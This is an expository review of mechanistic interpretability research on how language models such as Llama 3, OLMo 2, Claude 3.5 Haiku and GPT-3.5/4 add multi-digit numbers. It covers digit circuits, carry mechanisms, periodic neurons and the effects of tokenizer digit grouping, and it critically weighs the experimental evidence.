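Experiments support two different explanations of this step. In one, separate groups of neurons produce the hundreds, tens and units digits. In the other, the model computes the sum as a single quantity, without a separate carry.

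### When the operands reach the last position

Yao Yan's *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* tested which layers of Llama 3 8B still depend on the operands' positions. Yan ran the model on two different sums and copied vectors from one run into the other after a given layer, either at the last position of the prompt or at all the other positions. Up to layer 16, copying the last position never transferred the other sum's answer, while copying the rest did so about 99% of the time. From layer 17 on, the results were reversed, so the last position already holds all the information needed to produce the answer. This test can't show whether that information is the finished answer or just the operands.

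Yan also switched off attention in all layers from a certain point onward. Doing so from layer 18 onward barely affected accuracy. For layer 17 onward, a table in the paper shows accuracy falling to about zero, but the text describes it as unchanged.

A separate experiment in *Modular Arithmetic* supports the table. Baeumel and colleagues patched the output of one attention layer at a time and found that the second operand reaches the last position in layer 15 and the first in layer 16. If they count layers from zero, as is common, their layer 16 is Yan's layer 17, and switching it off would keep the first operand from reaching the last position. The operands arrive from layer 17 onward in OLMo 2 7B and in layer 39 in Llama 3 70B.

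After that, the MLP layers at the last position can finish the sum without further input from attention. Baeumel and colleagues looked in these layers for the neurons responsible for each digit.

### Finding the neurons for one column

The search used 1,000 sums of two three-digit numbers without carries. For each neuron and each column, Baeumel and colleagues measured how well the neuron's activation distinguishes the pairs of digits in that column. The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column. A neuron that processes the units digits should respond similarly to all three, and differently to sums with other units digits.

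The measure is the Fisher score,

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of sums with digit pair $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those sums, and $\mu$ is its mean over all sums. The numerator measures how much the activation differs between digit pairs, and the denominator how much it varies within each pair. The digit pair accounts for a share $F/(1+F)$ of the neuron's total variation.

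All neurons that score above a threshold form the digit circuit for that column. Baeumel and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and kept the best one for each circuit. In Llama 3 8B, the chosen thresholds were 0.6 for the units, 0.5 for the tens and 0.9 for the hundreds, which correspond to the digit explaining 38%, 33% and 47% of a neuron's variation. A neuron unrelated to the units would score only about 0.06 by chance, so the selected neurons respond to their column. But a neuron can be in the units circuit even if most of its variation comes from something else.

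These lenient thresholds make the circuits very large. In Llama 3 8B, the three circuits together include 60.3% of the MLP neurons in an average layer.

Baeumel and colleagues take the small overlap between circuits, below 2% at thresholds of 0.7 and higher, as a first sign that the model handles the columns separately, but the method makes a small overlap likely. At a threshold of 0.7, each column must account for at least 41% of a neuron's variation. Because the columns vary independently in these sums, a neuron can belong to two circuits only if everything besides those two columns accounts for less than 18% of its variation.

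A neuron can also score high without adding anything, because the score is based on pairs of operand digits and a neuron that responds to only one of the two can qualify. One neuron in layer 15 responds when the second operand ends in 2, and one in layer 17 when the first operand's tens digit is 0. Other neurons respond to the answer. One in layer 19 responds to whether it is even, one in layer 21 to a final 6, and one in layer 23 to answers from 900 to 999. The circuits therefore contain neurons that pass on operand digits as well as neurons that represent the result.

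### Changing one digit of the answer

To test whether the circuits affect the output, Baeumel and colleagues patched one circuit at a time. In one example, the model was solving 347 + 231 = 578, and they replaced the units circuit's values with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573, with the 5 and the 7 from the original sum and the 3 from the second.

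They repeated this for 200 pairs of sums, again without carries, whose answers differed in all three digits. In Llama 3 8B, each patch covered layers 15 to 24. The flip rate in the table is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changed to the intended one. The other columns give average changes in probability, in percentage points. The last two columns are not in the paper but follow from its figures. "Other mixes" are the remaining combinations of digits from the two answers, such as 773 or 778 in this example.

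| Model and circuit | Flip rate | Original answer loses | Intended answer gains | Other mixes gain | Everything else gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, units | 51% | 79 | 31 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B, tens | 33% | 57 | 23 | 8 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B, hundreds | 68.5% | 77 | 46 | 7 | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B, units | 24% | 37 | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B, tens | 15% | 29 | 18 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B, hundreds | 33.5% | 41 | 30 | 2 | 9 |
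| OLMo 2 7B, units | 44% | 86 | 28 | 24 | 35 |
| OLMo 2 7B, tens | 54% | 83 | 43 | 11 | 29 |
| OLMo 2 7B, hundreds | 51.5% | 78 | 37 | 6 | 34 |

The flip rates are modest for circuits of this size. In the 70B model, the original answer usually survives, which means that much of the information about each digit must reach the output by other routes. In the two smaller models, the original answer usually loses most of its probability, but a quarter to a third of the total probability goes to answers that match neither sum digit by digit, so the patches also do some general damage.

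The selectivity of the patches is better evidence than the flip rates. Patching a large set of neurons with no preference for a column would bring over information about all three digits and push the model towards the other sum's whole answer, 773. That answer never gained more than four points on average. The intended mix of digits, which was different for each circuit, gained more than any other mix in all nine cases. The number of neurons patched can't explain this alone, so these models keep information about the three columns at least partly separate, even though they read and write the digits as one token.

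Baeumel and colleagues apparently chose the thresholds using the same pairs, which would make the rates slightly too high. In a second set of pairs, which varied the first operand instead of the second, the rates for Llama 3 8B were 42.5%, 38.5% and 58.5%.

### Digit directions that change with their neighbours

The columns are not fully independent in the residual stream. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan defined the direction for a digit or column sum, such as a tens digit of 5, as the average vector for answers with that value minus the average for answers with other values. Yan calculated these directions separately for each value of the next column to the left, then compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

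For the sum of the units digits, the similarity between directions from different tens contexts fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. For the sum of the tens digits, it fell from 0.87 to 0.68. By the later layers, the model represents the same units sum differently depending on the tens. This would make sense if the vector is starting to encode which single token to output, because the output vector for 423 doesn't have to be a combination of separate codes for 4, 2 and 3.

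Yan then used the directions to edit answers. To turn 423 into 453, Yan subtracted the direction for a tens digit of 2 and added the one for 5. The edits worked with directions from sums that also had 4 in the hundreds place, but mostly failed with directions from sums with other hundreds digits. This is causal evidence that the direction for a tens digit depends on the hundreds digit.

Rotating the directions from the wrong context restored most of the effect, while a random rotation did not. Yan concludes that the digit codes keep their shape and only rotate from one context to the next. The editing test adds little support for this, because Yan fitted the rotation to match one context's directions to the other's. The rotated directions were therefore almost identical to the ones that already worked (similarity 0.99 or more at most layers). A harder test would leave some digits out of the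 fit and then edit those digits.

### Looking for the carry

None of the sums in the main digit-circuit experiments has a carry. Baeumel and colleagues therefore ran two more tests on Llama 3 8B, each with 200 pairs, in which the circuit's new values came from a sum with a carry.

| Circuit patched | Original sum | Source of the new values | Answer if only the digit changes | Answer if the carry comes too |
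|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 347 + 231 = 578 | 347 + 415 = 762 | 572 | 582 |
| Tens | 347 + 231 = 578 | 347 + 482 = 829 | 528 | 628 |

In both tests, the answer without the carry gained the most probability, and the answer with the carry gained much less. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably determine the carry.

The tests show that these circuits pass on little of the carry, but the search may have missed the neurons that do. As in Gemma 2 9B, the carry-free search would have missed neurons that activate only when there is a carry, and these could be in the same layers as the digit neurons. This can't fully explain the results for every model, though, because the tens circuit in Gemma 2 9B did pass on a carry.

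Probes give a very different impression. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on the last position's vector in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The probes became better at detecting whether the units, tens or hundreds produce a carry from about layer 14, and by layer 19 they were almost always right. The sum itself became readable at about the same depth, with probe accuracy rising sharply around layer 16. The probes identified the individual digits of the answer with high accuracy only after about layer 28. When Yan applied the model's output step to vectors from earlier layers, the correct answer first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

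Yan infers from this order that the model works out the sums and carries before the digits. The sum probes weaken this conclusion. They had to tell apart ten neighbouring answers, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the units digit, so the units digit was already readable at layer 19 when the other two digits were fixed. The digit probes may have succeeded later partly because their test was harder. They had to work across all three-digit answers, with only about 800 training examples against 3,200 for each group of sums.

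A linear probe can also recover a carry that the model doesn't use. In 36 + 59 = 95, for example, the carry from the units equals the tens digit of the answer minus the tens digits of the operands (9 − 3 − 5 = 1). A linear probe can do this subtraction, so if the vector contains those three digits in a suitable form, the probe can recover the carry even if the model never computed it separately.

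*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used causal tests to search Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B for a part of the vector that holds the units carry in sums of numbers with up to two digits. Replacing that part with the one from another sum should add or remove the carry and change nothing else. For example, replacing it in 17 + 25 = 42 with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer to 32.

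In half of the pairs, the numbers being added had the same tens digits, but only one of the two sums had a carry, for example 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. The best method seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers on these pairs, but the test can't distinguish the carry from the tens digit of the answer. Removing the carry from 92 gives 82, and so does replacing its tens digit with the 8 from the other answer.

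Random pairs can distinguish a patch that moves the carry from one that moves the leading part of the answer. Putting the tens digit of 30 + 47 = 77 into 42 gives 72, whereas changing only the carry would give 32. Mueller and colleagues report a total failure to isolate the carry on such pairs. Llama's best score over both kinds of pair was 65%, but a patch that moved only the leading part of the answer would already score about 53%, because it would be right on all the designed pairs and, by luck, on roughly 7% of the random ones. Gemma 2 2B's results were at chance level.

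This failure is what one would expect if Llama 3.1 adds without storing a carry, but it doesn't rule out a carry variable. The search covered two token positions and, for the best method, only 16 directions at each. It would have missed a carry stored in a more complicated form.

### Adding without a separate carry

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, appears to add in this way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced its internal computations on a range of tasks, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) summarises the result for 36 + 59. One path uses stored associations between sums and their answers to estimate that the answer is around 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95.

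Neither path needs to compute the carry separately. The last-digit path doesn't use it, and the rough-size path includes it only as part of the estimated total. Combining the two paths gives the correct sum as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, because the sum is then the closest number to the estimate with the right last digit. For example, if the last digit is 5 and the estimate is 92, the answer is 95, since 85 is further away.

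A model that uses the last digit along with its estimate of the total can tolerate much more noise in that estimate. In the graded account of Qwen3, the model rounds down a noisy estimate. If the total is 101 and the estimate is 99, rounding down gives the wrong hundreds digit. A model that has also computed the final 1 would choose 101, the closest number to 99 that ends in 1. This could help explain why Llama 3 8B, which computes the units digit in the same pass, got every hundreds digit right on two-operand sums in which the tens digits add up to nine.

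The evidence for the two paths in Claude is less direct than evidence from patching the model itself. The researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret, then calculate how much each unit contributes to later ones. Queloz and Beckmann explain that the resulting graph is approximate and leaves some of the computation in error terms that nobody can interpret.

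*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found similar components in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by analyzing the model's own neurons. When the model adds numbers from 0 to 99, one neuron in layer 21 tracks the last digit of the answer, another in the same layer tracks whether the answer is odd or even, and one in layer 28 tracks the tens digit. This result is also based on estimated contributions.

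Interventions in Llama 3.1 8B provide stronger evidence for adding without a carry. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of directions in the last position's vector that holds the sum of two numbers from 1 to 100. They tested whether replacing the vector's components along these directions would make the model answer with the sum from another prompt. This worked almost every time after the MLP in layer 18. In that MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, write mainly along these directions.

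| Change to the MLP in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Switch off the 28 neurons | 24% |
| Switch off all the others | 86% |

Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10, for example, responds the same way to sums of 5, 15 and 25. Neurons with the same period together write a point on a circle, and the point's angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. For 36 + 59 = 95, the angle corresponds to 5 on the circle of period 10 and to 95 on the circle of period 100.

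The circle of period 100 combines the units and tens in one step, so nothing has to be carried from one column to the next. The number 36 corresponds to 0.36 of a full turn and 59 to 0.59, which add up to 0.95. But 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a little noise could make one look like the other. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10, and on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. The long periods give the approximate position and the short ones the exact number, much like the two paths in Claude.

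To test the short periods, Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons with period 2 while the model answered questions about months. Probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

The questions about months also give good evidence that layer 18 computes a whole sum. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the vector into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, which has the same position as 14 on every circle up to period 100, so the hundreds digit must come from something else, at least for larger sums. Keeping only the 28 neurons caused errors mostly when both operands were large, so Feucht and colleagues suspect that their search missed neurons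 with longer periods.

### Separate digits or one sum

Different selection methods help explain why one group has 28 neurons and the other has 60% of a layer. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons in every layer from 15 to 24 based on what they respond to, which includes the operands' digits. Feucht and colleagues selected their 28 neurons only from layer 18, based on what the neurons write. Because Feucht and colleagues left the other MLP layers intact in their ablations, the 28 neurons account for most of one layer's contribution, not for the whole addition.

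The main conflict is over what a neuron represents. In a digit circuit, each neuron belongs to one digit column, but a neuron with period 20 depends on both the units and tens digits. It responds in opposite ways to 5 and 15, so its response to a given units digit reverses when the tens digit changes from even to odd. These responses largely cancel out when averaged over all tens digits, so the neuron gets a low Fisher score for the units digit even though it depends on that digit.

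The accounts also predict different answers in the test that put a units digit of 2 into 578. The model should answer 572 if it keeps its digits separate, but 582, the nearest number to 578 that ends in 2, if it combines the last digit with a separate estimate of the size. Over random digits, the nearest number is equally likely to have the original tens digit or one higher, so under the second account both kinds of answer should gain about the same probability. In Llama 3 8B, answers with the higher tens digit gained much less, which favours separate digits.

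Both accounts could be right about different layers. Llama may compute the sum as a whole in layer 18 and then split it into digits, which would be consistent with the single-digit neurons in layers 21 and 28. Baeumel and colleagues patched layers 15 to 24 together, so their patch would also have replaced digits that the model had already separated. Patching the units circuit in layer 18 alone would test this. If the model still holds the sum as one quantity in that layer, answers like 582 should become about as common as answers like 572.

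## Carries between three-digit tokens in Llama 3

Llama 3 8B adds three-digit numbers almost without error. Longer numbers are split across several tokens, so the model must write the left part of the answer before the right part, which may produce a carry. Accuracy tests suggest that the model predicts this carry mainly from the leading digits of the next tokens, though a rough estimate of those tokens' sum would lead to similar errors. Numbers of different lengths are also harder to add, because the tokenizer groups digits from the left and their tokens don't line up.

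### Adding chunk by chunk

Llama 3 reads 111382 + 111634 as 111, 382 and 111, 634, and writes the answer, 223016, as 223, 016. If we split each operand into a high and a low chunk, $a = 1000\,a_1 + a_0$ and $b = 1000\,b_1 + b_0$, the two chunks of the answer are

$$s_1 = a_1 + b_1 + c, \qquad s_0 = (a_0 + b_0) \bmod 1000,$$

where the carry $c$ is 1 if $a_0 + b_0$ is at least 1000 and 0 otherwise. (This assumes that the high chunks don't overflow as well.) Here the low chunks add up to 382 + 634 = 1016, so the high chunk of the answer is 111 + 111 + 1 = 223.

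The model writes 223 before 016. To get 223 right, it only needs to compute whether the low chunks add up to at least 1000, not their exact sum. Their leading digits are usually enough to determine this, but here they add up to 3 + 6 = 9, so the total could be anything from 900 to 1098. The tens digits add up to 8 + 3 = 11, which brings the total above 1000.

Each low chunk is a single token, so the model receives its three digits together. A model that added the low chunks exactly would be equally accurate whichever column the carry started in.

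### Tests on six-digit sums

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues tested this with three sets of 100 six-digit sums, without a solved example in the prompt. All the answers also have six digits, so their three-digit tokens always line up with those of the numbers being added.

| Carry into the thousands | Example | Leading digits of the low chunks | Total of the low chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
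| None | 111234 + 111514 = 222748 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 748 |
| From the hundreds | 111721 + 111435 = 223156 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 1156 |
| From the tens, through the hundreds | 111382 + 111634 = 223016 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 1016 |

The paper presents the results for Llama 3 8B only as a chart, in which accuracy drops sharply at the thousands digit in the third set. For Llama 3 70B it gives the accuracy at every digit:

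| Carry into the thousands | 100,000s | 10,000s | 1,000s | 100s | 10s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 77% | 79% | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| From the hundreds | 66% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 78% | 76% |
| From the tens, through the hundreds | 65% | 72% | 48% | 63% | 69% | 74% |

These figures are surprisingly low. *Modular Arithmetic*, by Baeumel and colleagues, reports that the same model got every three-digit sum right, but here it gets the first digit wrong in 30% of sums that have no carry. Something other than carries must be causing those errors, perhaps the format or length of the answer, so the useful comparison is between the sets at the same digit.

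At the thousands digit, accuracy is 31 points lower in the third set than in the first, far more than chance would explain with 100 sums per set. The second set is 12 points lower than the first, which is near the limit of what chance could produce. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 uses the same one-digit lookahead as Mistral and Gemma 2, regardless of its tokenizer and size. In their account, the lookahead covers only the first digit of the next chunk, which is why a carry from the hundreds is fairly easy and one from the tens is hard.

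The third set has no matching set in which the hundreds digits sum to nine and no carry is due, as in 111342 + 111634 = 222976. The tests on three-digit sums included such a set. Without one here, 48% accuracy could come from guessing or from a model that has some information about the tens digits but rarely carries when that information is inconclusive.

The next digit gives a hint of what happens after a missed carry. In the third set, accuracy at the hundreds is 13 points below the first set, a much smaller drop than at the thousands. So after wrongly writing 222, the model seems to write 016 more often than not, which gives 222016. It apparently adds the low chunks correctly once it comes to write them, when it is too late to pass on the carry. (The published figures don't show which errors occurred in the same answer, so this is only an inference.)

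### One digit or a rough total

The three sets also differ in how far the sum of the low chunks is from 1000, which could explain the results. In the first set, no column sums to more than eight, so the low chunks add up to at most 888. In the second, they usually add up to well over 1000. In the third, they always add up to between 1000 and 1098. A model that estimated this total with some error and checked whether it reached 1000 would also do worst on the third set.

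Such a model would be looking ahead by a whole token, only imprecisely. This is the graded account of Qwen3 applied to chunks, and it would fit the evidence that Llama 3.1 holds the sum of two numbers as one quantity in layer 18. Two kinds of sum would separate it from a one-digit lookahead:

| Sum | Leading digits | Total of the low chunks | One-digit lookahead | Rough total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
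| 111502 + 111501 = 223003 | 10 | 1003 | Easy | Hard |
| 111395 + 111695 = 223090 | 9 | 1090 | A guess | Fairly easy |

Even if the one-digit account is right, Llama 3 would need a different circuit from Mistral's. Mistral's carry heads miss distant columns because they attend only to the next one. A head in Llama 3 that attends to the token 382 reads a vector that represents all three digits. If the model then uses only the 3, either the head must copy only part of that vector or later layers must ignore the rest. Accuracy figures can't show which of these happens, if either.

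Activation patching could show how a carry crosses from one three-digit token to another, but no such study appears to have been published as of December 2026. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) pointed out that earlier circuit studies had used only single-token operands, and suggested extending the work to longer numbers. Later studies of Llama 3, such as *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, mostly used problems whose answers fit in one token.

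*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) is the nearest recent attempt, but it studies written-out working instead of direct answers. It replaced the vectors at the last eight tokens before a column's calculation with those from a problem with the opposite carry. Across 15 pairs of problems, this replacement favoured the predicted digit in 42.2% of cases and never produced the complete predicted answer. The paper describes these results as exploratory, and its controlled check of the method failed.

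An experiment on Llama 3 could compare 111382 + 111634 with 111342 + 111634. The prompts differ in one token, and their answers begin with 223 and 222. Patching one component at a time from the first run into the second would show which components can change 222 to 223. As a control, 111352 + 111634 = 222986 also changes the tens digit but produces no carry, so patches from that run should leave 222 unchanged. Patching would be worth testing at the position of 634 as well as at the end of the prompt, because attention can bring information about 382 to 634, and the model could add the two numbers' last three digits there before it reaches the equals sign.

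### Counting past 999

A carry can also cross several chunks. In *Arithmetic Without Numbers* (2026), the practitioner Alvaro Videla describes an experiment in which a Llama model saw four consecutive 15-digit numbers and had to write the next one. After 314582706123453, only the last chunk changes, from 453 to 454. After 314582706999999, three chunks change:

| | Chunks |
|---|---|
| Last number shown | 314, 582, 706, 999, 999 |
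| Next number | 314, 582, 707, 000, 000 |

The model must write 707 before either group of zeros, so it has to account for two chunks to the right. It got at most 18.75% of such cases right in any version of the test. Its most common error was to repeat the last number. When it had to continue the sequence for longer, it ended up repeating the same number again and again in 96.88% of these cases.

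Both percentages are what 32 cases would give (6 and 31 of them), so the samples may have been small. Another reason the task makes a carry easy to miss is that the first two chunks are always copies of the previous number's, and a model that keeps copying will write 706. After that, no correct answer is possible, and repeating 999, 999 gives the closest number to the right one that still begins with 314582706. The repetition may therefore result from one missed carry and not be a separate failure.

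Videla also measured accuracy on subtraction, which fell from 96.7% at six digits to 6.7% at 24, but doesn't attribute the drop to the same cause.

### Chunks that don't line up

In the six-digit tests and the counting experiment, every number has a length divisible by three, so the chunks line up. With other lengths, grouping from the left can put matching columns at different places inside their tokens:

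| Grouping | 1234 | 56789 | Answer, 58023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123, 4 | 567, 89 | 580, 23 |
| From the right | 1, 234 | 56, 789 | 58, 023 |

When the digits are grouped from the right, the chunk formula still works. The low chunks add up to 234 + 789 = 1023, and the high chunks plus the carry add up to 1 + 56 + 1 = 58. When the digits are grouped from the left, adding 123 and 567 would be a mistake, because 123 is in tens and 567 is in hundreds. The model has to split 123 into 12 and 3, join the 3 to the 4, and use 34 + 89 = 123 to find the carry. It can then compute the first chunk, 12 + 567 + 1 = 580.

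The answer can also be out of line with operands that match each other. The seven-digit numbers 8302080 and 3529456 have the same chunk lengths, but their sum has eight digits:

| Grouping | First operand | Second operand | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| From the right | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

When digits are grouped from the left, the first chunks and the carry add up to 830 + 352 + 1 = 1183. The answer's first token holds only 118, so the 3 goes at the start of the next token. When digits are grouped from the right, each answer chunk is the sum of the two chunks above it, and no carry passes between chunks.

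### The test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

This sum comes from Singh and Strouse, who ran the best-known test of grouping direction on OpenAI models from March 2023. Users can send these models only text, not tokens, so Singh and Strouse put a comma every three digits, counting from the right, to force the tokenizer to split the numbers there. They tested 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers and gave the models eight solved examples in the same format.

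| Model | Without commas (from the left) | With commas (from the right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas, so the gain isn't explained by how common commas are in ordinary text. The extra tokens over which the model can compute don't explain it either, because separators placed according to the usual left grouping, as in 830,208,0, often made the results worse, and extra spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't close the gap.

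In a larger test of GPT-3.5 with 1,300 sums, accuracy without commas was 8.25% on the 400 sums whose answers were longer than both operands and 94% on the other 900. In two thirds of those 900, the operands had different lengths, so their chunks didn't line up with each other. GPT-3.5 could apparently handle misaligned operands, as in 1234 + 56789, as long as the answer's chunks lined up with those of the longer operand.

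When the answer was longer, GPT-3.5 always got the first three digits right and, in every wrong answer, the fourth digit wrong, leaving aside the few answers with the wrong length or format. Singh and Strouse take this as a sign of a systematic but flawed procedure. The example suggests a possible flaw, at least for operands of equal length. The fourth digit is the 3 of 1183, which doesn't fit into the first token. The model seems to write 118 correctly and then lose the 3.

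Nearly all the remaining errors (24 of 25 with right grouping) were off by one in the last digit of an output token. That digit receives the carry from the next token, so these errors resemble the ones Llama 3 makes at the thousands digit, but they were much rarer. A model that followed the one-digit lookahead rule would get each carry between tokens right 95% of the time. These sums have two such carries, so it would get about $0.95^2 \approx 90\%$ of answers right. GPT-3.5 got 98%, so three-digit tokens don't by themselves restrict a model to one digit of lookahead.

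GPT-3.5 also did nearly as well when it was given the addition problem without commas and repeated it with commas before answering. Asking it to use commas only in the answer helped much less. The model could regroup the digits by writing them out again, but could not reliably do so within the forward passes that produced the answer.

### Grouping in newer models

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect persists in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when the model is given tokens grouped from the right directly, without separators. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, this grouping raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%, even though the model's own tokenizer never splits plain numbers this way. In the paper's experiments on other tasks, models generally answered in their usual tokens. If that was also true here, the gain came from how the model read the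 operands, not how it wrote the answer.

GPT-5 shows slight signs of the same problem. Bie and colleagues found that it added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three. At other lengths, the last token has only one or two digits. Misalignment between the operands can't explain the pattern, because both always had the same length and their chunks lined up. Nor can answers that are longer than the operands, because about 60% of answers were one digit longer at every length. The misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 follow the same three-digit pattern, while those of the single-digit models don't.

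Some developers now group digits from the right. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for its choice. Grouping this way requires the tokenizer to find the end of a number before it can place the first boundary, and Arcee's first rule took minutes on some documents with very long strings of digits. Its replacement cuts such strings into runs of at most 510 digits, splits off one or two leading digits where necessary, and divides the rest into threes.

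*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes a right-grouping version of GPT-4o's splitting rule among the variants it compares. *TokEval* (2026) scores tokenizers from 0 to 1 by how well their boundaries match groups of three digits counted from the right. Left grouping scores 1 on a six-digit number but 0 on one with seven or eight digits, where none of its boundaries match. The score doesn't measure suitability for addition in general. A single-digit tokenizer gets only 0.33 on a six-digit number because it adds four extra boundaries, even though digits in the same column always occupy the same place within their tokens.

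Regrouping the digits in a trained model's input can't show which tokenizer is best to train with, because the model learned arithmetic from one grouping. Singh and Strouse call for training the same architecture on the same data with different ways of splitting numbers into tokens. They note that even this comparison needs care, because three-digit tokens fit more text into the same number of tokens, so models trained on the same number of tokens would see different amounts of text.

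## Small models trained with different input and output tokens

Released models with different tokenizers also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are similar in size and split numbers differently, but they also have different training data and designs. Any of these differences could explain why one handles carries better than the other. Altıntaş and colleagues knew of no collection of models that differed only in their tokenizer, so they trained 14 language models with different tokenizers but the same architecture, starting weights and mix of training text.

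Even in such a collection, the tokenizer changes both how a model reads numbers and how it writes them. With a three-digit tokenizer, the model reads 347 as a single token and writes 578 in a single step. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues separated the two effects by training small models that can read numbers one way and write them another. They conclude that the output tokens cause the differences between models. Their results support this for how reliably the models learn, but the input tokens matter more than they suggest.

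### Four combinations of input and output

The task was to add two numbers with a sum of at most 999. Every model has four layers with four attention heads each, and about 3.4 million parameters. The models share a vocabulary that has a token for each integer from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a filler. A number written in digits uses only the tokens 0 to 9. With this vocabulary, the researchers could write the operands in digits and the answer as a single token, or the reverse, without changing the network.

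They padded all numbers to three digits and, in the main experiment, wrote them backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. This lets a model that writes one digit at a time start with the units, as in school addition, so any carry it needs comes from a column it has already added. Training penalised only errors in the answer.

Baeumel and colleagues trained 720 models, ten for each of 18 combinations of training settings in each of the four formats. A full run of 200,000 steps, with 256 sums per step, would include every possible pair of operands about 50 times or more, except for 500 sums the researchers kept for testing.

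With the settings used for the paper's main training curves, models that wrote digits learned quickly in every run, while models that wrote whole numbers did not learn reliably. The format of the operands made little difference to either result. This fits the paper's explanation that only models that write digits get separate feedback on each digit during training.

The results are different for the best models. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) for each format.

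| Operands | Answer | Whole answer right | Hundreds digit | Tens digit | Units digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

The last two rows share an output format but differ by almost 14 points, while the two mixed formats are nearly equal, so these figures don't track the output format. The curves cover all ten runs with one setting, whereas the table shows the best checkpoints from all settings. Writing whole numbers makes training less reliable, but a model that reads digits can still learn to do it almost perfectly.

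The two kinds of model that write whole numbers also seem to fail in different ways. Those that both read and write whole numbers got the units digit wrong in nearly all of their wrong answers, though the units column should be the easiest because no carry enters it. They got the hundreds digit wrong in only about a quarter of those answers. We would expect this pattern if they often estimate the size of the answer and come close. Among the models that read digits and write whole numbers, the weakest checkpoint got 96.8% of sums right, and all of its mistakes were to the left of the units digit, where carries matter.

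The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Baeumel and colleagues repeated the training with the numbers written forwards. For a model that uses only whole-number tokens, the task stays the same and only the labels change, since the token for 347 is as arbitrary as the token for 743. Yet this time the best checkpoints of these models averaged about 90%. Models that read digits and write whole numbers averaged about 95%, a much smaller lead than before.

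A likely reason for the gap is that a model with only whole-number tokens gets no direct evidence that numbers consist of digits. Fu and colleagues point out that nothing in such sums favours one base over another as long as every operand and answer is a single token. Using a larger model doesn't reliably close the gap. Fu and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters, almost a hundred times larger, on the same kind of sums. With AdamW, the training method that Baeumel and colleagues also used, one of two runs eventually learned to solve sums it hadn't trained on, and the other never did.

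### Whether digits are learned one at a time

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) describes six-layer models with about ten million parameters that learned to add four numbers below 1000 using single-digit tokens. The models learned the answer's leading digit first and its units digit last, whichever of the two they wrote first. Separate feedback on each digit suggests that a model could instead master the digits one by one, starting with the easiest. Training was faster overall when the models wrote the leading digit first, although this order requires carries that the model hasn't written.

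Zhao and colleagues attribute this to which correlations are easiest to learn. If one operand is in the 900s, the sum is probably large, so each operand's leading digit by itself helps the model estimate the leading digit of the answer. The units digit of the answer can't be estimated this way. If one operand ends in 7, the sum is still equally likely to end in any digit, so the model makes no progress until it takes all four units digits into account.

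When the researchers removed the training signal for the thousands digit, the models failed to learn the other three digits at all, even with the units written first. Those three digits don't depend on the thousands digit, so the removal would not have affected a model that learned each digit from that digit's training signal alone. Two operands have only 100 possible pairs of units digits, while four operands have 10,000 possible combinations, which may be why Baeumel and colleagues' models learned the units without trouble.

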